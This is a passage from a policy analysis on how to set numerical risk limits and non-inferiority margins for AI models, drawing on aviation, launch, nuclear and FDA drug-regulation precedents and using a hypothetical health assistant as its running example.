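Anyone who uses the aviation figure also adopts these assumptions. When Levy and Perl use one in a billion per hour for a car's emergency braking system, they apply a limit set for just one of 100 possible faults in an airliner. The limit suits the health assistant even less. If a conversation lasts six minutes, one failure in a billion hours is one in 10 billion conversations. At 10 million conversations a day, the limit would allow the assistant to delay one user's care about every three years. Most delays in care don't kill anyone, whereas a plane crash can kill everyone on board, and a developer that had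 to meet this limit would probably not offer health advice.

It makes more sense for a regulator to copy a limit from an activity that closely resembles the one it regulates. The FAA took its original launch limits mainly from the US Air Force, which had launched over 5,000 rockets under a limit of 30 in a million. In 2010 the Air Force decided it could raise its limit to 100 in a million for all hazards combined without harming public safety. NASA also adopted 100 in a million, and the FAA followed in 2016.

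The launch company Blue Origin asked the FAA for a limit of 1 in 1,000, because government launch sites had sometimes waived their own limits to allow risks that high. The FAA refused, saying there had been too few casualty-free launches with risks above 1 in 10,000 to justify a higher limit. It added that a normal limit should be stricter than what a regulator might accept in unusual circumstances. This seems sensible, because if the normal limit matched the most generous past exception, regulators would soon make exceptions to it too.

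But the record can't provide much support for 1 in 10,000 either. Even if 5,000 launches had all been exactly at that limit, the expected number of casualties would have been only 0.5. A record with no casualties is unsurprising at both 1 in 10,000 and 30 in a million, so it can't show which limit is better. The FAA relied mostly on the judgement of two experienced agencies.

The FAA also expressed the limit to one significant figure, so a calculated risk of 149 in a million rounds down to 1 in 10,000 and passes. The consultancy ACTA objected that this made the limit 50% more lenient in practice. The FAA answered that nobody can calculate launch risk precisely enough for the difference to matter. For one Delta II rocket, valid methods had given estimates of the chance of failure from under 2% to over 4%. An AI limit of 1 in 100,000 would need a similar rounding rule.

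#### Britain's two limits

Britain has two limits for the yearly risk to a member of the public, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million. When the risk falls between them, operators must make it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means adopting any safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Knochenhauer and colleagues report a looser upper limit of 1 in 1,000 for workers.

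These figures are based partly on the risks people take in ordinary activities such as driving. Koessler and colleagues cite the British safety regulator's 1992 report on nuclear power as an example of reviewing such risks. But an upper limit that is somewhat too lenient does less damage under this arrangement than a single limit copied from elsewhere would, because an operator just below the upper limit must still reduce risk further where reasonably practicable. Critics object that "reasonably practicable" is vague and that the duty to keep reducing risk can stifle innovation.

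#### The US nuclear safety goals

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission started from the risks that people near a plant already face. Under its 1986 policy, a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to a neighbour's risk of sudden death from other accidents, and no more than 0.1% to area residents' risk of dying from cancer. "A thousandth of what you already face" is much easier to defend to a neighbour than an unexplained power of ten, though the Commission still had to choose the 0.1%.

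Engineers need a measure of risk they can calculate from a reactor's design. In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan give the working limits as 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year for core damage and 1 in a million for a large release of radioactivity. France's limit for core damage is ten times stricter. The US has a little over 90 operating reactors, so if each were exactly at the 1 in 10,000 limit, one core would be damaged about every century on average.

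#### How far the limits differ

Many regulators use one in a million a year as the acceptable risk of death to one person, and *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU* finds the same figure across the EU countries it compares. It judges the figure low enough because it is at most about 1% of the lowest death rate in the Danish population. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because much of it comes from regulators copying one another without confirming the reasoning.

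Regulators have no such agreement about large accidents. According to a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, the yearly probability that regulators accept for an accident with 1,000 deaths ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion. The limits below include both ends of that range. The Norwegian, Flemish and Dutch figures come from putting 1,000 deaths into each place's formula.

| Yearly limit for an accident with 1,000 deaths | Unacceptable above | Acceptable below |
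|---|---|---|
| UK, transport of dangerous substances | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
| Norway, used by some offshore oil operators for risk to the public | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| Flanders, hazardous industrial sites | 1 in 100 million | no separate figure |
| Netherlands, nuclear plants | 1 in a billion | no separate figure |
| Switzerland, fixed installations and tunnels | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 billion |

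Scope explains some of this difference, since a limit for a whole transport activity should be looser than a limit for one tunnel, but it is unlikely to explain a factor of 100,000. A developer free to choose which industry to copy could justify almost any number.

### Working it out from costs and benefits

Cost-benefit analysis at least makes the reasons for a number explicit. Let B be the average benefit of one conversation with the health assistant, H the average harm of one failure, and p the probability of a failure in one conversation. The expected net benefit of a conversation is B − pH. This is positive as long as p is less than B/H, so the break-even limit is:

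δ = B/H

If a conversation is worth $0.02 to the user and a failure does $2,000 of harm, the limit is 0.02/2,000, or 1 in 100,000. The running example's limit could have been set this way. At that rate, 10 million conversations a day produce $200,000 of benefit and 100 failures, which do $200,000 of harm. The current model fails ten times as often, so it does $2 million of harm a day for the same benefit and, on these numbers, should not be in service.

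The hard part of using the formula is choosing its inputs. Suppose the $2,000 covers extra treatment and suffering but not deaths. To include deaths, an analyst needs the share of failures that are fatal and a value for a life. Haugen and Rausand report that common values run from $1 million to $15 million. (This "value of a statistical life" is what people would pay for small reductions in risk that add up to one death avoided, not the price of a particular person.) With the benefit still at $0.02, the limit is as follows.

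| Share of failures that are fatal | Limit if a life is worth $1 million | Limit if a life is worth $15 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 105,000 | 1 in 175,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 150,000 | 1 in 850,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 600,000 | 1 in 7.6 million |

The strictest of these limits is about 70 times lower than the most lenient. The benefit is just as hard to estimate. Two cents is a guess, because a conversation might save someone a trip to the doctor or only tell them what they already knew. If the true benefit could be five times higher or lower, the strictest possible limit becomes about 1,800 times lower than the most lenient.

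An analyst who is unsure about the harm should average the possible harms and then calculate the limit, because averaging the limits themselves gives a result that is too lenient. Suppose H is equally likely to be $2,000 or $200,000. The two break-even limits are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million, and their average is about 1 in 200,000. But the expected harm of a failure is $101,000, which gives a limit of about 1 in 5 million. Nearly all of that expected harm comes from the worse possibility, so a limit based on the most likely harm will be too lenient whenever there is a realistic chance of something much worse.

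Regulators have found benefits difficult to measure. Koessler and colleagues describe how maritime regulators derived an acceptable ratio of deaths to benefits from aviation, which has good statistics and an excellent safety record. The regulators used company revenue to measure benefit. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would work for AI, because revenue may not reflect benefits such as scientific advances. Measuring benefit by revenue would also give a free health assistant a benefit close to zero, however many people it helped.

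Even with perfect inputs, break-even is a very low standard. A model exactly at the limit does as much harm as good, so society would be no worse off without it. Cutting failures from 100 to 50 a day, for example, would be worth $100,000 a day, so the developer should do it if it costs less than that, even though the model already meets the limit.

The British approach would demand more than that. Haugen and Rausand note that near the upper limit, the British regulator multiplies the value of a safety measure by ten before comparing it with the cost. The developer would then have to make any improvement that cost less than $20,000 per failure avoided. Break-even works better as an upper limit of this kind, with a duty to improve below it, than as a target. (A company that bears only part of the harm would calculate a more lenient limit than society would.)

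The formula also doesn't account for who gains and who loses. At the limit, 100,000 people gain two cents each and one of them loses $2,000. Many people would accept that trade for themselves, but they might object if the losses always fell on the same group, such as users who describe their symptoms in a second language. An upper limit on each person's risk would prevent the worst cases. The Dutch took something like this approach to flood defences. *Derivation of new safety standards in the Netherlands* describes how planners considered the risk to individuals, the risk of many deaths at once and the economic risk, then set the standard by the strictest of the three.

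### Asking the people exposed

The FDA has used a survey to find out what risks patients would accept. In *Incorporating patient-preference evidence into regulatory decision making*, Ho, Gonzalez and colleagues (2015) surveyed 540 American adults with obesity about weight-loss devices. Respondents chose between hypothetical devices that differed in several ways at once, including how much weight patients lose, how long the loss lasts and how likely the device is to kill them. This method, called a discrete-choice experiment, doesn't require respondents to name an acceptable risk of death, which few people could do sensibly.

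A statistical model can use enough choices of this kind to estimate how much of one thing people will give up for another. The researchers built a tool that calculates the highest risk of death a patient would accept for a given weight loss, or the smallest weight loss that would justify a given risk. For example, a risk-tolerant patient would accept a 1 in 10,000 risk of death to lose about 10% of their body weight and keep it off for five years.

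In January 2015 the FDA approved the Maestro system, an implant that acts on the nerve between the brain and the stomach, even though it had missed a target in its main trial. Treated patients were supposed to lose at least 10 percentage points more of their excess weight than the control group, but they lost only 8.5 points more. Among its reasons for approval, the FDA cited the survey's finding that some patients would accept the risks for the weight loss they could expect.

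A developer or regulator could run the same kind of study for the health assistant. Respondents might choose between an assistant that answers almost everything and one that fails less often but sends more people to a doctor unnecessarily. The results would replace the guess of two cents with evidence about what users want.

Such a survey should not decide the limit alone. The FDA's tool could focus on risk-tolerant patients because nobody else has to have the implant. But a developer releases one model to everyone, so the most cautious users would have to accept a limit chosen for the most risk-tolerant or stop using the model. Fischhoff and colleagues also warn that people may have no settled preferences on unfamiliar questions, and that their answers can then depend on the wording. Finally, the probabilities are much smaller than those in the obesity study. Respondents can picture 1 in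 10,000 as one person in a small town, but it's doubtful that many would answer differently for 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million.

Surveys of users don't help set an acceptable failure probability when the victims are other people. Someone who wants an uncensored chemistry assistant can't consent on behalf of the people a terrorist might poison with its help.

### Numbers for catastrophic risk

Rudner wondered what probability the Manhattan Project's scientists had demanded before they tested the atomic bomb. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, told the writer Pearl Buck in 1959 that he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million. At that limit, the expected toll among the roughly 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, whom nobody had consulted, was about 7,000 deaths.

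*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) defines the "Compton constant", named after the physicist Arthur Compton, as the probability that a race to build artificial general intelligence ends in humans losing control of the Earth. The paper calls on developers to estimate this probability, which is different from deciding how high it may be.

Limits from other industries give very different answers to that second question. The common limit on an individual's risk of death, one in a million a year, would allow a one in a million chance of extinction every year, since extinction would kill each individual. That is 8,000 expected deaths a year in a world of 8 billion people. The formula used by some Norwegian offshore operators would allow 1 in 800 billion. The Dutch formula would allow about 1 in 64 billion trillion, and nobody could ever show that a technology met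 that limit. These formulas can't settle the matter, because none was meant for extinction and none counts the people who would otherwise have lived later. But they show that an individual limit alone is far too weak for a harm that would affect everyone at once.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), from the University of California, Berkeley, gives the most detailed recent recommendations. It proposes thresholds for some of the risks in eight categories, including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, deception and economic disruption, to help companies keep a promise from the 2024 Seoul summit to define the risks they would consider intolerable. The paper recommends aiming for thresholds that are "good, not perfect", because data are scarce and the technology is changing quickly. It also recommends preventing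 intolerable harm rather than dealing with it afterwards.

A limit is useless if nobody can tell whether a model meets it, which Koessler and colleagues regard as the main argument against risk thresholds for AI. There have been few incidents to learn from, so estimates rely on risk models and expert judgement. Developers know what their systems can do, while governments know more about who might want to misuse them. A numerical limit also gives a company a reason to produce a low estimate, and such large uncertainty makes a low estimate easier to justify.

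Koessler and colleagues reply that a risk threshold should inform decisions without determining them. They would use it mainly to help set capability thresholds, which developers can test more reliably. The developer first adopts a limit on the risk, then identifies the ways a model could cause the harm, and finally asks what level of capability, with what safeguards, would bring the risk to that limit.

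The invented weapons example from the discussion of OpenAI's framework shows what this adds. In that example, 100 people tried each year, safeguards stopped 99% of them, and one attempt succeeded every 20 years. If the limit were one success every 1,000 years, the safeguards would have to stop 99.98%. If 1,000 people tried each year under the same limit, they would have to stop 99.998%. The last digit isn't reliable, but the calculation gives "sufficiently minimize" a meaning that outsiders can dispute.

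Koessler and colleagues suggest splitting up the estimates to make it harder for companies to manipulate them. Different assessors could each estimate a model's effect on one step of a biological attack, such as planning it, acquiring the material, producing it or releasing it, so that no single assessor controls the total. Regulators could also check the estimates or make their own.

Nuclear regulators' experience offers some support for using limits as guides. Knochenhauer and colleagues found that most regulators treat their numerical criteria for existing plants this way. A plant that exceeds a criterion doesn't automatically have to close, but its operator must find out why and plan how to fix it. Calculated risks have often risen simply because the analyses became more thorough, so strict enforcement would have been rather arbitrary. The criteria have still led operators to discover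 weaknesses and modify their plants.

Nuclear operators, however, need a licence from a regulator that can examine their calculations. A frontier developer whose estimate exceeded its own limit could record that the limit had informed its decision and release the model anyway. To prevent this, Koessler and colleagues suggest that a company that exceeded the limit could be required to carry out further tests, or to notify its board or a regulator with the power to veto the release.

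## Setting a margin against an existing system

A developer with a model already in service can compare a successor with that model instead of a fixed limit. It then needs to know whether the successor is worse by more than a tolerable amount, called the non-inferiority margin, Δ. The health assistant's current model fails once in 10,000 conversations, or about 1,000 times a day. Under a 20% margin, a successor could fail up to 1.2 times in 10,000, causing as many as 200 more cases of delayed care a day.

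A successor can be allowed to fail slightly more often than the current model for two reasons. First, it may be better in other ways, such as by sending fewer people to a doctor unnecessarily. Second, no finite test can show that two failure rates are exactly equal, so under a margin of zero, a successor just as good as the current model would almost never pass.

### The non-inferiority test

Let N be the new model's true failure rate and C the current model's. The test chooses between two hypotheses:

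- Null hypothesis: N − C ≥ Δ (the new model is worse by the margin or more)
- Alternative: N − C < Δ (it is worse by less than the margin, or better)

The evaluators test each model on n conversations and measure failure rates of a for the new model and b for the current one. The 95% upper confidence bound on the difference is approximately:

U = (a − b) + 1.645 × √[(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)) / n]

The new model passes if U is less than Δ.

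Suppose the evaluators use 3.1 million conversations per model and the current model fails 310 times. A 20% margin then allows 62 extra failures. If the successor fails 320 times, the upper bound on extra failures is about 51, so it passes. If it fails 340 times, the bound is about 72, so it doesn't pass. Its measured failure rate is only about 10% higher than the current model's, but the true increase could be more than 20%.

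The FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) describes the same test for drugs, with a stricter significance level of 2.5%. The FDA warns that passing rarely shows that two drugs are equivalent. In a large enough trial, a new drug can even be shown to be worse than the old one and still pass, because the whole confidence interval can lie between zero and the margin.

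### Why "no significant difference" does not show safety

An ordinary significance test starts from a different null hypothesis, that the two failure rates are the same. If the results don't reject it, either the models are about equally safe or the test was too small to tell them apart.

Suppose the evaluators test each model on only 100,000 conversations, and the current model fails 10 times and the successor 17 times. Two equally good models would differ by at least this much about 18% of the time, so the developer could truthfully report no statistically significant difference. But the upper confidence bound is 15.5 extra failures per 100,000 conversations, or about 1,550 a day, which is far above the margin of 200 a day.

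A developer that wants to find no significant difference between two models does best by testing very little. With 1,000 conversations per model, most tests would find no failures by either model, even if the successor failed twice as often. In a non-inferiority test, however, a small sample raises the upper bound on how much worse the successor might be, which keeps it from passing.

Two trials of diabetes drugs of the same class show how misleading it can be to read a non-significant result as evidence of safety. According to a background paper by the FDA (2018), patients who took saxagliptin in the SAVOR-TIMI trial went to hospital with heart failure significantly more often than patients on placebo. The EXAMINE trial of alogliptin found an increase of similar size that wasn't statistically significant. EXAMINE was shorter and recorded about half as many cardiovascular events in its main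 analysis (621 against 1,222). Anyone who took non-significance to mean safety would have called saxagliptin risky and alogliptin safe from nearly the same estimate. The FDA said only that nobody knew whether a longer trial of alogliptin would have found the same thing as SAVOR-TIMI.

It would also be a mistake to reject a successor only because its failure rate is significantly higher. If each model held 100 million conversations, and the current one failed 10,000 times and the successor 10,500 times, the difference would be highly statistically significant. But the successor would be at most about 7% worse, well inside a 20% margin.

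A developer also can't turn a failed comparison into a successful one by choosing a margin afterwards. If a trial was designed to show that a drug was better and failed, the FDA does not accept a claim of non-inferiority based on a margin the company chose after seeing the results.

#### Poor tests make models look alike

Careless work in a drug trial tends to hide differences between the drugs. This can make a trial fail if it is meant to show that one drug is better, but it helps a new drug pass a non-inferiority trial. Since 1985, FDA regulations have included a warning about a version of this problem, which is that similar performance by two drugs may mean that "both drugs were effective or that neither was effective".

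The same can happen with the health assistant. Suppose the current model fails in 10 of every 100,000 conversations and its successor fails in 13, which is 30% worse. If graders also wrongly count 10 harmless conversations in every 100,000 as failures, the measured rates become 20 and 23 per 100,000. The successor then looks only 15% worse, and with enough test conversations it would pass a test with a 20% margin.

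Drug researchers can guard against this by adding a placebo group. If the trial can't distinguish the old drug from a placebo, it couldn't have detected a bad new drug either. But some patients then go without a treatment that works. Evaluators of AI models can avoid that problem by including a model they know is worse and running it on simulated or recorded conversations, where it can't hurt anyone. If the test doesn't show that this model is worse, they shouldn't rely on the test to approve the successor.

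### How drug regulators choose the margin

Companies often compare a new drug with an existing one because it would be unethical to give seriously ill patients a placebo. Such a trial can't directly show that the new drug works at all. The FDA deals with this by using two margins:

- M1 is the whole effect of the existing drug compared with placebo, which statisticians estimate from past trials. If the new drug might be worse by M1 or more, it might do nothing.
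- M2 is the largest loss of that effect that would be clinically acceptable. It can't be larger than M1 and is usually smaller.

The FDA used this method to evaluate reteplase, which dissolves the blood clots that cause heart attacks. Past trials suggested that an older drug, streptokinase, reduced the death rate by 2.6 percentage points compared with placebo. To be cautious, the FDA set M1 at 2.1 points, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval. It then reports "a clinical decision" that a new drug should keep at least half of that benefit, which made M2 1.05 points. A trial ruled out an increase in the death rate that large, and the FDA approved reteplase.

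M1 came from data, but using it required assuming that streptokinase still worked as well as it had in the past. M2 came from a judgement that losing up to half the benefit was tolerable. That loss could have meant up to 105 more deaths per 10,000 patients than with streptokinase.

#### Absolute and relative margins

A margin can limit either the difference between two rates or their ratio. In the streptokinase trials, death rates among placebo patients fell over time. If streptokinase kept preventing the same proportion of deaths, it would save fewer lives per 10,000 patients, and a fixed M1 of 2.1 points would be too generous. The FDA therefore used a ratio for tenecteplase, a later clot-dissolving drug. The existing drug reduced deaths by at least 22%, and tenecteplase had to keep half of that reduction, or 11%. This meant the death rate with tenecteplase could be at most 0.89/0.78, or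 1.14, times the rate with the existing drug. The trial's upper bound for this ratio was 1.104, so tenecteplase passed.

The same issue arises with the health assistant, where a margin of 2 failures in 100,000 conversations is 20% of the current model's rate of 10 in 100,000. If the share of conversations about emergencies halved, the current model would fail 5 times in 100,000, and the fixed margin would let a successor fail 40% more often.

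M1 is harder to work out for the health assistant. It should be the number of delays in care that the current model prevents compared with having no assistant. Suppose that 1.5 in 10,000 of these users would have delayed urgent care without the assistant, against 1 in 10,000 with it. M1 would be 0.5 in 10,000, and any margin above 50% could let through a model that was worse than having no assistant. A drug company can estimate M1 from past placebo trials, but the developer would probably have to run its own trial.

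#### The dispute over M2

When the FDA published a draft of its guidance in 2010, EFSPI, a European federation of statisticians in the pharmaceutical industry, asked it to drop M2 and require only M1. EFSPI argued that a placebo-controlled trial only has to show an effect greater than zero, and that a trial against an existing drug should not have to show more. It also argued that dropping M2 would remove an "uncomfortable need" for a subjective decision that people often didn't understand well. The FDA kept M2, and Citeline's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes* reported that it did not provide a new definition.

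The FDA's reply to the main argument is convincing. Researchers use these trials because it would be unethical to deny patients the existing drug, and for the same reason it would usually be unacceptable to give them a drug that loses most of the existing drug's benefit. Dropping M2 wouldn't remove the value judgement, because it would set the tolerable loss at nearly the whole benefit. For reteplase, that would have meant tolerating up to 210 more deaths per 10,000 patients instead of 105.

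Critics also questioned whether the law allowed the FDA to compare drugs in this way. The FDA responded by citing a 1995 statement by President Clinton and Vice President Gore that new treatments for life-threatening diseases must be "as effective as alternatives that are already approved". Taken literally, this requirement is stricter than M2 because it doesn't allow a new treatment to lose half the benefit.

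The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) takes a somewhat different approach. Under the draft, a company can't justify a margin simply as a fraction of the old drug's effect. It also has to consider what the loss would mean for patients, because half of a very large benefit may be far too much to give up.

The two regulators also disagree about whether a drug's other advantages can justify a wider margin. The FDA may allow a wider M2 if the new drug has fewer serious side effects. The EMA would not let a company widen the margin for advantages it only expects. The company should first demonstrate them in the trial, and regulators can then weigh them against any loss of effectiveness. The EMA's approach seems better suited to AI models, since a developer can nearly always claim that its new model will be more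 useful.

### Margins for harm

All of this concerns how much less effective a new drug may be than an existing one. The FDA's guidance explicitly makes no recommendations about using non-inferiority trials to evaluate safety, which is the closer parallel to a limit on an AI model's failures.

Safety margins are harder to justify than efficacy margins because they often have no equivalent of M1. A new drug that loses all of the old drug's benefit is useless, so that benefit is a natural maximum for the efficacy margin. A drug might raise the risk of heart attacks by 10%, 30% or 80% compared with placebo, but there is no natural threshold at which the increase becomes unacceptable.

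The EMA's draft calls a drug's safety non-inferior if the drug doesn't cause an "unacceptably large increase" in the risk of an adverse reaction. It bases the margin on a clinical justification such as "an acceptable increase in risk". This is correct but almost circular, and the EMA doesn't suggest a number for the margin.

### The FDA's 2008 rule for diabetes drugs

In December 2008 the FDA set a number for the increase in cardiovascular risk that companies had to rule out in new drugs for type 2 diabetes.

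Until then, companies could win approval mainly by showing that a drug lowered blood sugar. Trials typically lasted a year or less, according to slides from the Duke Clinical Research Institute (2020), and generally needed only 300 to 600 patients to take the drug for six months and 100 for a year. They often excluded people with heart disease. These trials therefore revealed little about cardiovascular risk, even though cardiovascular disease is the leading cause of death among people with diabetes.

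The FDA lists several warnings that this was dangerous. In 1970, researchers reported that patients on the drug tolbutamide died of cardiovascular causes about two and a half times as often as patients who only changed their diet. In 2005, an analysis of muraglitazar found deaths, heart attacks or strokes in 1.47% of patients who took it and 0.67% of those who didn't. In 2007, an analysis of 42 trials suggested that the widely used drug rosiglitazone (Avandia) raised the risk of a heart attack by 43%. An FDA committee voted 22 to 1 to keep rosiglitazone on the market, and the FDA did so.

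A large trial called ACCORD added to the worry in 2008. Doctors tried to lower some patients' blood sugar further than usual, and 257 of those patients died, compared with 203 of those given standard treatment. This cast doubt on whether lower blood sugar was enough to show that a treatment helped patients.

#### The two limits

In July 2008 the FDA asked an advisory committee what to do. A majority thought it reasonable to require an upper bound of 1.2 to 1.4 on the relative risk, the rate of cardiovascular events with the drug divided by the rate without it. The rule in the FDA's *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008) had two limits instead of one:

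| Upper bound of the 95% confidence interval before approval | What followed |
|---|---|
| 1.8 or higher | The company had to run a further large safety trial before applying |
| Between 1.3 and 1.8 | The FDA could approve the drug, but would generally require a trial after approval to show a bound below 1.3 |
| Below 1.3 | The company generally needed no further cardiovascular trial |

The FDA added that a bound below 1.8 wouldn't always be enough. For example, a best estimate of 1.5 for the relative risk would not reassure the agency.

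The guidance gives no reason for either limit, but the looser one greatly reduces the number of events a trial must record. If a drug has no effect on cardiovascular risk, a trial with two equal groups and 90% power needs about 42/(ln R)² events to rule out a relative risk of R. This gives about 122 events for a limit of 1.8, about 611 for 1.3 and about 1,260 for 1.2, the strictest limit in the committee's range. The company testing semaglutide before approval planned its trial, SUSTAIN-6, to record at least 122 events.

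The first limit let a drug reach patients with about a fifth of the evidence that the second required, but it allowed a larger possible harm in the meantime. Among the high-risk patients in SAVOR-TIMI, roughly 3.5% a year had a heart attack or stroke or died of cardiovascular causes. At that rate, a relative risk of 1.8 would mean nearly three extra events a year for every 100 patients, and a relative risk of 1.3 would mean about one.

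#### What the trials cost and found

Companies complained about the expense. Pink Sheet (2008), a trade publication, reported that a company might need 4,000 to 6,000 patients at about $30,000 each, which comes to $120 million to $180 million before long-term follow-up. An Eli Lilly executive acknowledged that the rule might double the cost of development programmes, according to Managed Healthcare Executive's *Diabetes drug delays stir controversy*. Alexander Fleming, a former FDA regulator, said that the trials added three to four years and used up patients who could have joined other research. Mark Pfeffer of Harvard disagreed, saying in the same AJMC report that "You can never, never really have enough safety data."

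The trials did produce much better evidence. Before the rule, by the FDA's count, the companies' development programmes had recorded 40 cardiovascular events for saxagliptin, 38 for liraglutide and 18 for alogliptin. The later trials recorded 1,222, 1,302 and 621 respectively. Even if 40 events had split equally between two groups of the same size, the upper bound on the relative risk would have been almost 1.9. With 1,222 events split the same way, it would have been about 1.12.

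By 2018, companies had completed trials of eight drugs, and no trial had found an increase in the main cardiovascular risk. Some of the drugs, including semaglutide and liraglutide, reduced it. The *Report from the 4th Cardiovascular Outcome Trial (CVOT) Summit* describes how these unexpected benefits led specialists to revise their treatment guidelines. The trials also found harms that the FDA's limit did not cover, such as the heart failure in SAVOR-TIMI and a higher rate of amputations with canagliflozin.

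#### Why the FDA replaced it

In October 2018 the FDA asked its advisory committee whether companies should still have to rule out an unacceptable cardiovascular risk for every new diabetes drug, even without any sign of a problem. AJMC reported that the committee voted 10 to 9 in favour of keeping the requirement, and that members on both sides called for changes.

The FDA withdrew the rule in March 2020 anyway. The draft replacement, *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020), explains that none of the trials had found the kind of increased risk the rule was meant to catch, and that committee members had opposed a one-size-fits-all approach to trials after approval. Its recommended minimums for testing include 4,000 patient-years on the drug and 600 patients with established cardiovascular disease. It no longer has a general limit on relative risk, although the FDA can still ask a company to rule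 out "a meaningful degree of risk" if a particular concern arises.

Nobody could have known from 40 events that the eight results would be reassuring, so those results don't show that the 2008 rule was a waste of money or that the fear behind it was unreasonable. Companies may also have abandoned riskier drugs early because they knew they would have to test them properly. The stronger argument for the change is that the FDA had learned a lot about several classes of drug from the trials, so it would probably learn less from another large trial of a similar drug.

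The change does have a drawback, because the old rule explicitly specified how much extra risk companies had to rule out. A minimum number of patient-years also implies a level of risk that the trials would fail to detect, but readers now have to calculate it.

### MASAI: a margin for AI in breast screening

The Swedish MASAI trial applied a non-inferiority margin to an AI system. In the group that received standard screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, AI assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists based on the estimated risk of cancer, and marked suspicious areas for them.

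*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main result, the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers found between screenings. A better reading would have caught some of them earlier. The margin was 20%, so the researchers had to rule out an interval cancer rate with AI support that was 1.2 times the rate with standard reading.

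*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 without. The ratio was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the AI-supported method met the margin. It also detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, against 73.8% without AI, with no loss of specificity. An earlier analysis found that it reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

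A 20% margin on 1.76 per 1,000 allows about 35 extra interval cancers per 100,000 women. Whether that is tolerable depends partly on how the women benefit. Breast radiologists are in short supply, as Lund University notes, so a method that halves their reading could shorten waits elsewhere or keep a screening programme running. Someone whose cancer went undetected might reasonably judge this trade-off differently from the manager of a screening service.

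The trial passed narrowly, and the same results would have failed with a margin of 15%. The rates imply only about 80 to 95 interval cancers in each group, which is few for such a tight margin. The trial passed because the AI group did noticeably better. If AI-supported reading and standard reading had been equally good, the trial would have had a little under a one in four chance of passing.

A position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, also confuses non-significance with non-inferiority. It describes the 12% reduction in interval cancers as "nonsignificant in the noninferiority design". The trial tested whether AI was more than 20% worse, and it ruled that out with statistical significance. The reduction was non-significant only as evidence that AI was better, because the confidence interval included 1.

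MASAI's margin also excludes some harms. Sánchez points out that the trial did not measure breast cancer deaths or overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused problems.

### How the cost of testing widens the margin

The number of conversations needed to test the health assistant's successor depends mostly on the margin. If the two models are in fact equally good and p is their failure rate, the number per model is approximately:

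n = 2p(1 − p)(1.645 + 0.842)² / Δ²

1.645 corresponds to a one-sided significance level of 5%, and 0.842 to a power of 80%. Because the margin is squared, halving it quadruples the amount of testing. The table assumes an invented cost of $1 to grade each conversation.

| Margin | Extra failures allowed per day | Conversations per model | Cost of grading both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 12.4 million | $24.7 million |
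| 20% | 200 | 3.1 million | $6.2 million |
| 50% | 500 | 495,000 | $990,000 |
| 100% | 1,000 | 124,000 | $250,000 |

A developer that pays for the test saves about $5.9 million by choosing a margin of 100% instead of 20%. If its new model is actually 50% worse than the current one, the new model would have almost no chance of passing with the 20% margin but roughly a 30% chance with the 100% margin. If it passed, users would suffer 500 more failures a day. At the earlier guess of $2,000 per failure, that is $1 million of harm a day. Users would bear most of this harm, which would exceed the developer's saving within a week.

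The wider margin makes it easier for a good successor to pass a test of a given size, so a developer in a hurry has a second reason to prefer it. If each release is allowed to be somewhat worse than the last, the failure rate can drift upwards.

This pressure can exist even when everyone acts in good faith. The FDA acknowledges that M2 is often half of M1 at least partly because a stricter margin would make trials impractically large. It says companies rarely use a stricter margin in large cardiovascular trials, "even if this might be clinically reasonable". So although the FDA describes M2 as a clinical judgement, the cost of the trial helps determine how much benefit patients may lose.

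Cheaper testing would help. For instance, a developer could use an AI model to grade the conversations, provided that the grader's mistakes didn't make the two models look more alike than they are.

The FDA's two limits for diabetes drugs offer another way to reduce the pressure. A regulator could require the health assistant's developer to rule out an 80% increase in failures before release, which would take about 190,000 conversations per model, and a 30% increase afterwards, which would take about 1.4 million. Diabetes trials needed years to record enough events, but with half its users on each model, the assistant would reach 1.4 million conversations per model in under seven hours. Finding out which users had delayed urgent care would take longer.

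The EMA's draft is firmer about what to do when the right margin is too expensive to test. It says it is bad practice to "define an arbitrary achievable margin" instead. The company should acknowledge that a trial of feasible size can't meet the expected standard. If the health assistant's developer could afford only 124,000 conversations per model, it would have to admit that it hadn't shown the successor to be within 20% of the current model, and whoever decides on release would have to take that into account.

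## Choosing the baseline, and drift from release to release

A margin limits how much worse a release may be than its comparator. If each release becomes the comparator for the next, nothing limits how far the failure rate can rise over several releases.

Suppose each successor to the health assistant's current model fails 10% more often than the model before it, which is well within a 20% margin. After five releases, the assistant fails 1.6 times in 10,000 conversations, more than the 1.5 in 10,000 assumed earlier for people with no assistant. After twelve, it fails 1.1¹² = 3.1 times as often as the original, and about 3,100 users a day delay urgent care instead of 1,000.

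Larger tests don't prevent this drift. With 3.1 million conversations per model, a successor that is truly 10% worse has about a one in three chance of passing a test with a 20% margin. With 100 million, it would pass almost every time, and correctly, because 10% is within the margin.

### Biocreep

Drug researchers call this kind of drift biocreep. If drug B is non-inferior to drug A, and drug C is non-inferior to drug B, then B may have lost some of A's benefit and C may have lost more. *A victim of its own progress*, an article about trials of migraine drugs, points out that these small losses can go undetected when the trials have no placebo group to confirm that the older drug still works.

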